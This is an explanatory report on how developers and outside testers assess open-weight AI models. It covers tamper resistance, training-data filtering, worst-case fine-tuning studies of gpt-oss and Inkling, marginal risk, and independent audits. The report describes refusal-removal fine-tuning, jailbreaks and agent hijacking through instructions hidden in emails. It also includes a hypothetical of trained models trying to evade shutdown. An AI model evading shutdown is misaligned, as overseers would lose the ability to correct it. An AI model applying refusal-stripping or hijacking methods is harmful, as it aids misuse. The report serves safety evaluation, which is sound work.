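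The newer defences are also vulnerable to attacks other than fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that well-known, simpler attacks raised success rates against defended models from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. A model card's claim that dangerous knowledge has been "unlearned" is best read as meaning that the model scored badly on a particular test, unless the developer also shows that the score stays low after unrelated fine-tuning and with different question formats.

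### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can avoid having to remove knowledge from a model by leaving it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same kind of text, with and without material related to biological threats.

The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list of specialist vocabulary and let through any document with fewer than two of them. A small classifier then sorted the rest by whether they were about the unwanted subject. The classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model. The stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search had flagged, which removed 8.42 per cent of the main training set, including a good deal of harmless science.

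The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on 24,453 specialist documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens (words and word fragments). The models remained substantially resistant throughout, and for more than ten times as long as the best earlier defences in the comparison. Training them on Wikipedia text also brought back no knowledge of biological threats, a test that the unlearned models had failed.

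O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge outside biology, common-sense reasoning and text comprehension. This is a better result than TAR's, though they caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss. The models were also weak by current standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP biology questions, and none of the models had learned to hold a conversation.

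The filter failed when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models then answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Going further by training models on deliberately false biology also failed, and often increased their scores on the restricted questions.

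How much the failure matters depends on what a would-be attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right passage for the model could read it themselves, so the model adds little. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search more effectively than beginners, and expect that a model with expert knowledge may also be better at finding and using sources than one without it. If they are right, filtering would still hinder a beginner who relies on the model to do the research. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

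Filtering has worked less well against unwanted behaviour. For Safety Pretraining, Maini and colleagues (2025) trained small models on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. After refusal training, these models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues attacked variants of one of these models and found that the variants did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, and that those facts come from a small number of documents. A model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without such facts, so removing documents does little to prevent either.

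By that reasoning, filtering should work best where dangerous knowledge is specialised and easy to separate from useful knowledge. Hacking is a harder case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question. Success in biology isn't guaranteed either, since OpenAI found the filtering used for gpt-oss ineffective when it adversarially fine-tuned the model.

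Model cards rarely contain enough detail to judge whether a filter worked. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documents for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, in anything from a few sentences to a whole section for IBM's Granite 3.3, and some of those described later training stages rather than the original data. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, although developers may have used it without reporting it. O'Brien and colleagues found that developers who said they had filtered their original training data didn't explain exactly what they had removed or how they had checked the result. Without those details, a reader who learns that a developer removed texts on dangerous pathogens can't tell whether the filter caught nearly all of them or only half.

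### Making a durability claim checkable

Makers of safes face a similar problem, since any safe can be opened eventually. Qi and colleagues mention the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer who expects a burglar with better tools or more time can see that the rating doesn't cover that case. Readers of a model card can't judge a safeguard's limits this way if the card only describes it as "tamper-resistant".

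A developer should first state which modifications it tried. Fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data, compression, merging and edits without training are all separate tests. The list should also include different prompts and supplied documents, although these leave the weights unchanged. Twenty variations of one attack should count as one kind of attack. The developer should also run each attack several times and report the most successful run.

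The effort an attack takes is harder to express in one number. It is usually measured in training steps, but a step can involve a few examples or hundreds, and good data may matter more than the number of steps or examples. The attack on the filtered models took O'Brien and colleagues about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The online essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the likely cost at around $200. The specialist texts were a much larger expense, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests had cost over $200,000. Assembling comparable material would be a real obstacle for an attacker, but one who obtained an existing collection would pay for little more than the computing. A useful claim about resistance to such attacks therefore gives the number of steps, the amount of text, the computing time and the source of the data.

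The third thing to report is the point at which the safeguard failed. Testing a model only before and after an attack can miss this point. *TamperTest*, a testing framework for open-weight models, tracks safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests at the start, 85 per cent after 200 steps and 20 per cent after 400. A model card that reported only the result at 200 steps would be accurate but badly misleading. The card should also report general ability, because an attacker gains little if the attack makes the model useless. If the testers found no point of failure, they should say where they stopped, since a stronger attack might still succeed.

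O'Brien and colleagues report enough detail to support a claim of this kind, including the length of the attack and the finding that supplied text defeated the filter. A developer with a much larger model would need to rerun the tests, because resistance at 6.9 billion parameters may not carry over to hundreds of billions.

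## Capability tests that allow for later modification

Determined users can usually stop a model from refusing requests once its weights are published, so a developer also needs to know how much the model could then help them. In a capability test, testers give the model tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure or breaking into a practice computer, and count how many it completes. The testers choose the instructions, the tools and the time allowed, but someone who downloads the weights can change all of these and train the model further.

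### Why an ordinary score is a lower bound

Apart from chance variation, a developer's test score is the least that a capable attacker can expect from a model's open weights, but it gives little idea of how much more the attacker could get. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks in its developer's test, and an attacker trains a copy on similar tasks and gets it to 45. If the training had made the model worse, the attacker could have gone back to the original file, which still completes 30.

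Refusals can completely hide a model's ability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. After they trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above their estimate for human experts. They criticize developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, for estimating possible harm from how often the released version refused.

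Limits on test length can also lower a model's score. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg and Gottumukkala (2026) ran models on a 50-task security benchmark whose published rules allow 70 messages per task. That limit cut DeepSeek-v4-flash off in 12 tasks, while a limit of 250 cut it off in none. They note that models that take more turns don't necessarily give worse answers. An attacker with a private copy of a model can run it for as long as they can pay for the computing.

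Testers can get closer to what an attacker could achieve by modifying the model themselves. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or its internal activity, to tests that vary only the prompt. The researchers used both kinds of attack on models protected by leading unlearning and safety-training methods. A model's resistance to many attacks depended on a small number of underlying factors, and the success of some tampering attacks correlated with that of prompt attacks the researchers had held back. Modifying a model can therefore give testers some idea of how it would fare against jailbreaks that haven't been invented yet. *TamperBench* (2026) collects tampering attacks and the tests that go with them in one toolkit.

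Tse and colleagues write that prompt-only tests give a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour and that tampering gives a tighter upper bound. The second claim is too strong if it means a limit nobody could exceed. When a fine-tuned model fails a task, someone with better data or more patience may still get the same weights to succeed. Modification mostly raises the lower bound, bringing it closer to the model's actual worst behaviour.

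People can get more out of a model over time, even though its published weights stay the same, because training methods and the software for running AI agents improve. A copy downloaded in 2025 may do more in 2027 than any tester could get from it at release, so a capability result should include the date of the test. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe.

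### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

A worst-case evaluation measures what a model can do after a capable adversary has modified it. OpenAI published the best-known example, by Wallace and colleagues, on 5 August 2025. They assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This adversary could train gpt-oss much further but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

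The researchers then took the role of an adversary and trained gpt-oss-120b further with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

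For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse the web as it reasoned, using a mixture of public and internal biology questions. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI had another of its models, o3, insert errors into existing procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI's researchers gave the model a command line, a browser and 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also tested the model on five simulated networks that required it to carry out a series of steps. They did not test self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI's safety framework tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was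 nowhere near a worrying level.

The open-weight models used for comparison were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The closed model was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its framework's "High" level. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals.

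| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Written questions about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting procedures that are not online | Lower | Clearly higher |
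| Four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About the same | About 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both zero | Not compared |

The biology training made a large difference, partly because gpt-oss stopped refusing. The cybersecurity training made hardly any difference. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so the training couldn't help by removing refusals. Even after training, it didn't try the browser in 74 per cent of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 per cent. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as losing track of time, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches.

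Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the hacking results, and none added more than four percentage points. Giving the model more attempts helped, but slowly. They estimated it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them at least once. An attacker using a private computer to search public code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

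According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High capability in either domain. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, and found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. Wallace and colleagues wrote that these results contributed to the decision to publish the weights, although the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

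### How far the results can be trusted

OpenAI didn't fine-tune the competing open-weight models, so their scores understate what an attacker could get from them. The comparison therefore probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, which makes the finding that the lead was small more believable.

The finding that gpt-oss stayed below High is less certain. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may not have reached the model's full ability. Their training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their agent tools were simple. They also didn't restore the dangerous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Some of the hacking scores were uncertain by several percentage points, and most of the tests used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones.

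Readers also can't check how far below the High threshold gpt-oss was, only that it scored below o3 on most tests. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the methods before the release. Its account of the review (METR, 2025) describes o3 as close to High because the model had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that the decision was holistic, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which it did not share.

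METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR lists eight as implemented and considers the request for clear criteria only partly met. The review improved the study. METR asked for further checks on the test of published procedures, which had overestimated performance in an earlier version, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version.

The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions but removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request. The assumed adversary also did not cover some possibilities, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains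 the model extensively and publishes the new weights for others to build on.

### Releases since gpt-oss

The study's comparisons with other models became outdated sooner than its measurements. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues reported that every model they had evaluated was well below High in cybersecurity. By April 2026, according to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Anthropic was reporting that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. Open-weight models stronger than Kimi K2 have also been released, so gpt-oss now adds less to the existing risk than it did at release. A developer publishing weights now can use OpenAI's method but needs to compare its model with current ones.

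The nearest equivalent from 2026 is the testing by Thinking Machines, an American company that published the weights of its model Inkling on 15 July. The company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. It reports that these versions gave no new help and were comparable to existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, with FAR.AI covering weapons and cyberattacks. None found a capability that would meaningfully raise the risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

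Thinking Machines gives readers less evidence about Inkling than OpenAI gave about gpt-oss. It describes removing refusals but no training to make the model better at biology or hacking, which was the more demanding half of OpenAI's study. It also gives its conclusions without the scores behind them. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) has a long table of benchmark results for Inkling and eight other models, but mentions the "refusal-suppressed variants" in only one sentence. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro gives more numbers, but its testers tried jailbreaks rather than further training.

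Such tests were rare before Inkling too. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers still evaluate open-weight models with practices designed for closed ones. They propose "proportional evaluation", which accounts for the specific risks of publishing weights. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met their standards PE1 to PE4, and most met none. The count measures what developers tested, so a model that fails the standards may still be harmless.

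### Which attacker the test represents

A worst-case result depends on who the testers imagine. Zhang complains that developers often leave this unstated or describe it inconsistently, and proposes six attributes for describing an attacker:

- technical skill
- prior knowledge of the subject, such as biology
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- the time available

He wants developers to settle these before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before seeing its results. A developer that chooses the attacker afterwards could pick one weak enough for the model to pass. Wallace and colleagues are fairly clear about their adversary's skill, data and budget, but they don't give a time limit.

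Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four tiers by what they can do to the weights. The last column below adds a test that would represent each tier.

| Tier | What they can do | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software and published jailbreaks, without changing the weights | Try known jailbreaks on the released model |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on a single machine with public tools | Remove refusals with a cheap, widely used method |
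| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model and build agent software around it | Train on specialist tasks and add tools |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data and computing comparable to a developer's | Repeat an effort on the scale of OpenAI's |

A developer worried mainly about amateurs can't rely on the first row alone. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. An amateur who downloads it then only needs to know how to run a file.

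### Marginal risk

A high score after modification doesn't by itself show that a developer should withhold a model, because attackers may already have something as good. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) defines marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk, and notes that a release could also lower a risk.

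Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 tasks that would matter to someone making a biological weapon. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Model and condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| New model, as released | 12 |
| New model, after modification | 46 |
| Best existing open-weight model, as released | 38 |
| Best existing open-weight model, after the same modification | 44 |
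| Best closed model, with its refusals and filters removed by its developer | 58 |
| Best closed model, as a persistent jailbreaker can use it through the service | 25 |

Comparing the two open-weight models as released makes the new one look much safer, at 12 tasks against 38. That difference comes from refusals an attacker can remove. Comparing the modified new model with the unmodified older one gives an increase of 8, which is too high because an attacker can modify the older model as well. The useful calculation is:

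increment = new model's score after modification − best score an attacker can already reach

Here an attacker can already complete 44 tasks with the older open-weight model and 25 with the closed one. The new model raises the highest score from 44 to 46, a difference that chance alone could produce.

The calculation excludes the figure of 58 because no outsider can use the closed model in that condition, but the figure still gives some indication of what open-weight models may be able to do in a few months. If no comparable open-weight model existed, the attacker's best alternative would be 25 and the increment would be 21. OpenAI's comparison with a refusal-free o3 also needs some care, because outsiders can't use that version either. Wallace and colleagues used it as an upper estimate of what an adversary could get by jailbreaking o3 or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts.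 If real attackers could get less, gpt-oss added more than the comparison with o3 suggests, although the comparison with other open-weight models is unaffected.

A rise in test scores is only a rough guide to a rise in risk. Solving two more tasks matters far more if they cover the step that usually defeats attackers than if they cover skills attackers already have. A model can also add risk without scoring higher if it is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune. Thinking Machines considered this for Inkling, asking whether its accessibility or its ability to handle images and sound would make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use.

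*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' full method. An analyst specifies the threat, examines the risk that would exist without open models, examines the defences that would exist without them, presents evidence of the marginal risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The invented scores supply part of the evidence but don't cover defences. Kapoor and colleagues' conclusions also need updating. In 2024, they judged that the marginal risk was low for automated vulnerability detection, but somebody would have to reassess this for an open-weight model with the skills of Mythos Preview.

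### When small increments add up

Tse and colleagues repeat a warning from Bengio and colleagues that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each release looks acceptable by itself. Continuing the invented example, suppose that experts consider a model dangerous once it completes 60 tasks, and that developers treat any increment below 5 as small. The best open-weight model completes 44. Six developers then publish models in turn, each completing 3 more tasks than the last, for scores of 47, 50, 53, 56, 59 and 62. All six releases pass the marginal test, but the sixth is past the danger level.

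Each developer can truthfully say that its own release changed little. Withholding the third model might have achieved nothing if a competitor was about to publish one as good. The marginal comparison is relevant to that developer's decision, but it doesn't measure how far open-weight models as a group have advanced. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem in their own study and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

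An absolute limit doesn't move each time a competitor publishes something. Tse and colleagues argue that the limit should be lower for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, since more people can modify it and the developer can't intervene afterwards. A capability that was too dangerous to publish one year may also be tolerable the next if society's defences improve, for example because DNA synthesis companies screen orders more carefully or software companies fix flaws faster. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review whether the combined effect of past releases has changed the right limit. A developer could do this by reporting how much each model differs both from the best open-weight alternative available that day and from a reference point that stays fixed for several years.

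### What to publish and what to hold back

A worst-case disclosure should identify the weights and describe the attacks, just as a claim about built-in safeguards should. It is most useful to outsiders if it also contains:

- the date of the tests
- the assumed attacker's skills, data, budget and time
- the tools the model could use, and any methods that failed to raise its scores
- scores before and after modification, with their margins of error
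- the open and closed models used for comparison, and whether the testers modified them in the same way
- the threshold for an unacceptable result, set before testing
- how the results affected the decision to publish
- who reviewed the work, what they saw and what they were free to say.

The developer should also say what would prompt a new test. Tse and colleagues suggest retesting the affected parts whenever the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release change materially. That works for the developer's next model. For weights already released, it would also be a good reason to test again if somebody else published a better fine-tuning method or new agent software.

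Some details would help an attacker more than a reader. OpenAI didn't publish the modified weights, which would have given people the model the study was meant to warn about. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms, and judged that the benefits of sharing this much outweighed the risk. Developers also have good reason to withhold specialist training data, precise settings and the model's dangerous answers. Keeping the test questions private also prevents future models from learning the answers in training.

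Outsiders then have to take more on trust. A confidential review can partly make up for this. OpenAI gave METR a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of a modified version of o4-mini, another OpenAI model. METR could use this material to criticise the method without making the material public.

The risk of helping attackers is a weak reason to withhold overall scores or thresholds. Knowing that a model answered 40 per cent of a set of unpublished questions correctly, or that its developer would have stopped at 50, doesn't teach anyone how to make a pathogen. An attacker might use the scores to choose between models, but could also download several and try them. Without the scores and thresholds, readers can't tell whether a model passed comfortably or narrowly.

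## What outsiders can verify from published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of the model, but others can then test it thoroughly. Anyone with suitable computers can run the developer's test questions on a copy and compare the scores. They can also run tests the developer left out, including modifying the model as an attacker would.

### Openness as a safety measure

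Supporters of open models see this scrutiny as a safety benefit. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of more than 45 AI specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024. They argue that openness allows independent scrutiny, gives insight into how a model works internally and protects people who build on a model from unexpected updates.

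Researchers can use Gemma Scope, a set of tools for Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models, to break a model's internal activity down into patterns they can try to interpret. Anyone who runs the weights can also see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Many services return only the finished answer, so their users cannot tell a refusal that was 51 per cent likely from one that was 99 per cent likely.

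Downloaded weights also stay the same, so someone who tests them in March can repeat the test on the same model in September. A hosted model may change in between under the same name. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to an earlier version after outsiders found the update excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm.

The organisers of the meeting already favoured openness, and in 2023 they had coordinated an open letter that called it "an antidote not a poison". François and colleagues also concede that testers have too few benchmarks for images, sound and the world's many languages. Outsiders can check a model once its weights are published, but they still need a suitable test and a reason to run it.

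### What each kind of access allows

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) consider what auditors need and distinguish four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Do published weights provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own requests | Yes |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as word probabilities | Yes |
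| White-box | Everything inside the model, and the ability to fine-tune it | Yes |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Only if the developer publishes these too |

An auditor with only black-box access can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. The auditor must also guess which of countless possible requests might cause a failure, and can easily miss a jailbreak or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers). A developer that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

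White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. With the weights, an auditor can calculate how small changes to a request would affect the chance of a harmful answer, then follow the most promising changes until one works. An auditor using an ordinary service would have to find the same wording largely by trial and error.

This is a strong argument for giving auditors white-box access, but a weaker one for publishing weights. Casper, Kolt and colleagues themselves describe secure research sites, legal agreements and special interfaces that let an auditor run any analysis without copying the model. A developer could offer all of these for a closed model, but it would then choose the auditor and set the terms, as OpenAI did when METR reviewed its gpt-oss study. Once the gpt-oss weights were public, anyone could test them and publish the results without OpenAI's permission.

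*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box tests should be the minimum for any audit because they show how a system behaves, work for any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. But they can't show what happens to an open-weight model after fine-tuning.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: an accurate score and a flattering selection

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 by running its own copy of the model on cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It first ran GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced DeepSeek's published result. This confirmed the score and showed that CAISI had set the model up properly.

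CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. It had committed to them in advance, so it couldn't pick tests by their results. The table gives six of the scores, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Questions | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
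| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Not public | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (programming) | Not public | 44 | 60 | 78 |

The last three benchmarks did not appear in DeepSeek's report. V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old, in DeepSeek's own data, but level with GPT-5, then eight months old, in CAISI's evaluation. The DeepSeek score that CAISI reproduced was accurate, but a buyer who read only the benchmarks DeepSeek selected would have overrated the model.

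CAISI combined its results with a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, chosen so that this formula fits the results as well as possible:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's scale, a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 should solve about 75 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. But the formula gives each model a single ability score. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in competition mathematics and trailed it by 16 points on PortBench, so the eight-month lag is an average of very different results.

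CAISI may not be impartial. Its announcement of its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models included a statement by the US commerce secretary that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda, and notes that Artificial Analysis's index shows a steady gap between American and Chinese models, while CAISI finds a widening one. This disagreement is about the trend and doesn't affect V4 Pro's individual scores.

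Published weights let a second examiner test the same model. AISI found V4 Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on short hacking tasks. In AISI's simulated network attack, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. These results cover only cyberattacks, but they also show V4 Pro well behind the models DeepSeek compared it with. Anyone can rerun the public benchmarks, but CAISI keeps PortBench private to stop developers from training on it, so readers have to trust CAISI instead of DeepSeek on that test.

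### GLM-5.2: results the developer had not reported

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and tested a compressed version, which Z.ai itself appeared to serve. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test, which also helped check that compression had not noticeably weakened the model. For its own mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had published, because scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. Without the prompt, outsiders could have wrongly concluded that Z.ai had exaggerated its scores.

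Z.ai called GLM-5.2 the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks and placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, if hacking counts as coding. But on PortBench alone it scored 41.7 per cent, no better than V4 Pro's 43.8 given margins of error of about 5 points. Opus 4.8 scored 60.7, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

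Z.ai had reported no benchmark results for cyberattacks, agent hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's tests were new information on all three:

- ExploitBench measures how far a model can turn 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4 per cent of the possible steps, compared with 38.1 for Opus 4.8 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview.
- For hijacking, CAISI hid malicious instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents that an AI agent had to read. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system wrote new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.
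- GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. It never refused during ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits step by step, even though each could run to 300 messages.

The last result matters most to readers of model cards, because a refusal rate based only on the 30 short requests would have suggested far more protection than the model gave during a long technical task. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

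Outsiders can run tests that a developer has little reason to run. In November 2025, CAISI tested how often Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The model agreed with very few of them in Spanish or Arabic, about 7 per cent in English and about 26 per cent in Chinese, so testing only in English would have missed most of the effect.

### Kimi K3: testing before the weights were out

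Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, while the model was available only as a service. The two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability came from one benchmark, ExploitBench, and had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

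K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20. In the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

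GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24 per cent in the joint one. Because two outside measurements of the same published model can differ by a few points, a similar difference between a developer's figure and an outsider's is not evidence of dishonesty.

The joint assessment gave readers only a partial warning before the irreversible release of the weights. AISI had said that once the weights were public, it would test K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models.

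### What the weights leave hidden

Outsiders can't recover a list of training documents from the weights. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders also can't repeat a model's training without its data and training code. If a developer claims to have filtered that data, outsiders can test the model's knowledge but can't determine what the filter removed, and model cards rarely include that information. The public summary of training data that EU law requires gives outsiders a starting point, but they can't use it to rebuild the dataset.

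Good scores are also harder to interpret when the training data is unpublished. A model may do well on a public benchmark because it has the skill or because it saw the questions in training. V4 Pro's weaker results on private tests could mean that it saw the public questions in training, or that it is better at science than at unfamiliar programming tasks.

A release normally contains one finished version, although the developer may have trained and rejected several others. Suppose a company trains five versions, finds that four of them try to evade shutdown, and publishes the fifth. Outsiders could test the fifth thoroughly and confirm that it behaves well, but they would never learn that the company's training method usually produces models that try to evade shutdown. That would be important to know before the company's next release.

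Unreported tests are just as hard to detect. CAISI could measure GLM-5.2's hacking ability, but it couldn't tell from the weights whether Z.ai had never tested for it or had tested and withheld the results. The weights would be identical either way, even though publishing a model despite a known danger is a different decision from publishing it without checking.

Outsiders also cannot learn from the weights why the developer decided to release them. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article for Transformer, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the decision rests solely on the developer's judgement. They point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. Those companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders could "only take their word for it". Later tests could show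 whether the models were dangerous, but not whether the companies had good grounds for releasing them at the time.

### Cost, hidden behaviour and late results

The largest models are too big for most outsiders to run. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, as in the compressed format CAISI used for GLM-5.2. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would nearly fill eight of them. Uncompressed weights would take twice the space, and fine-tuning the whole model requires several times as much. Even developers can run short of computing power. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity.

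Testers can instead pay a host to run the model. AISI estimated that one long run of its network attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But hosting gives testers only black-box access to a configuration they don't control. CAISI avoided hosts' services and warned that tests run through them might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. In practice, mainly governments, companies and well-funded laboratories can run the deepest checks on the largest models.

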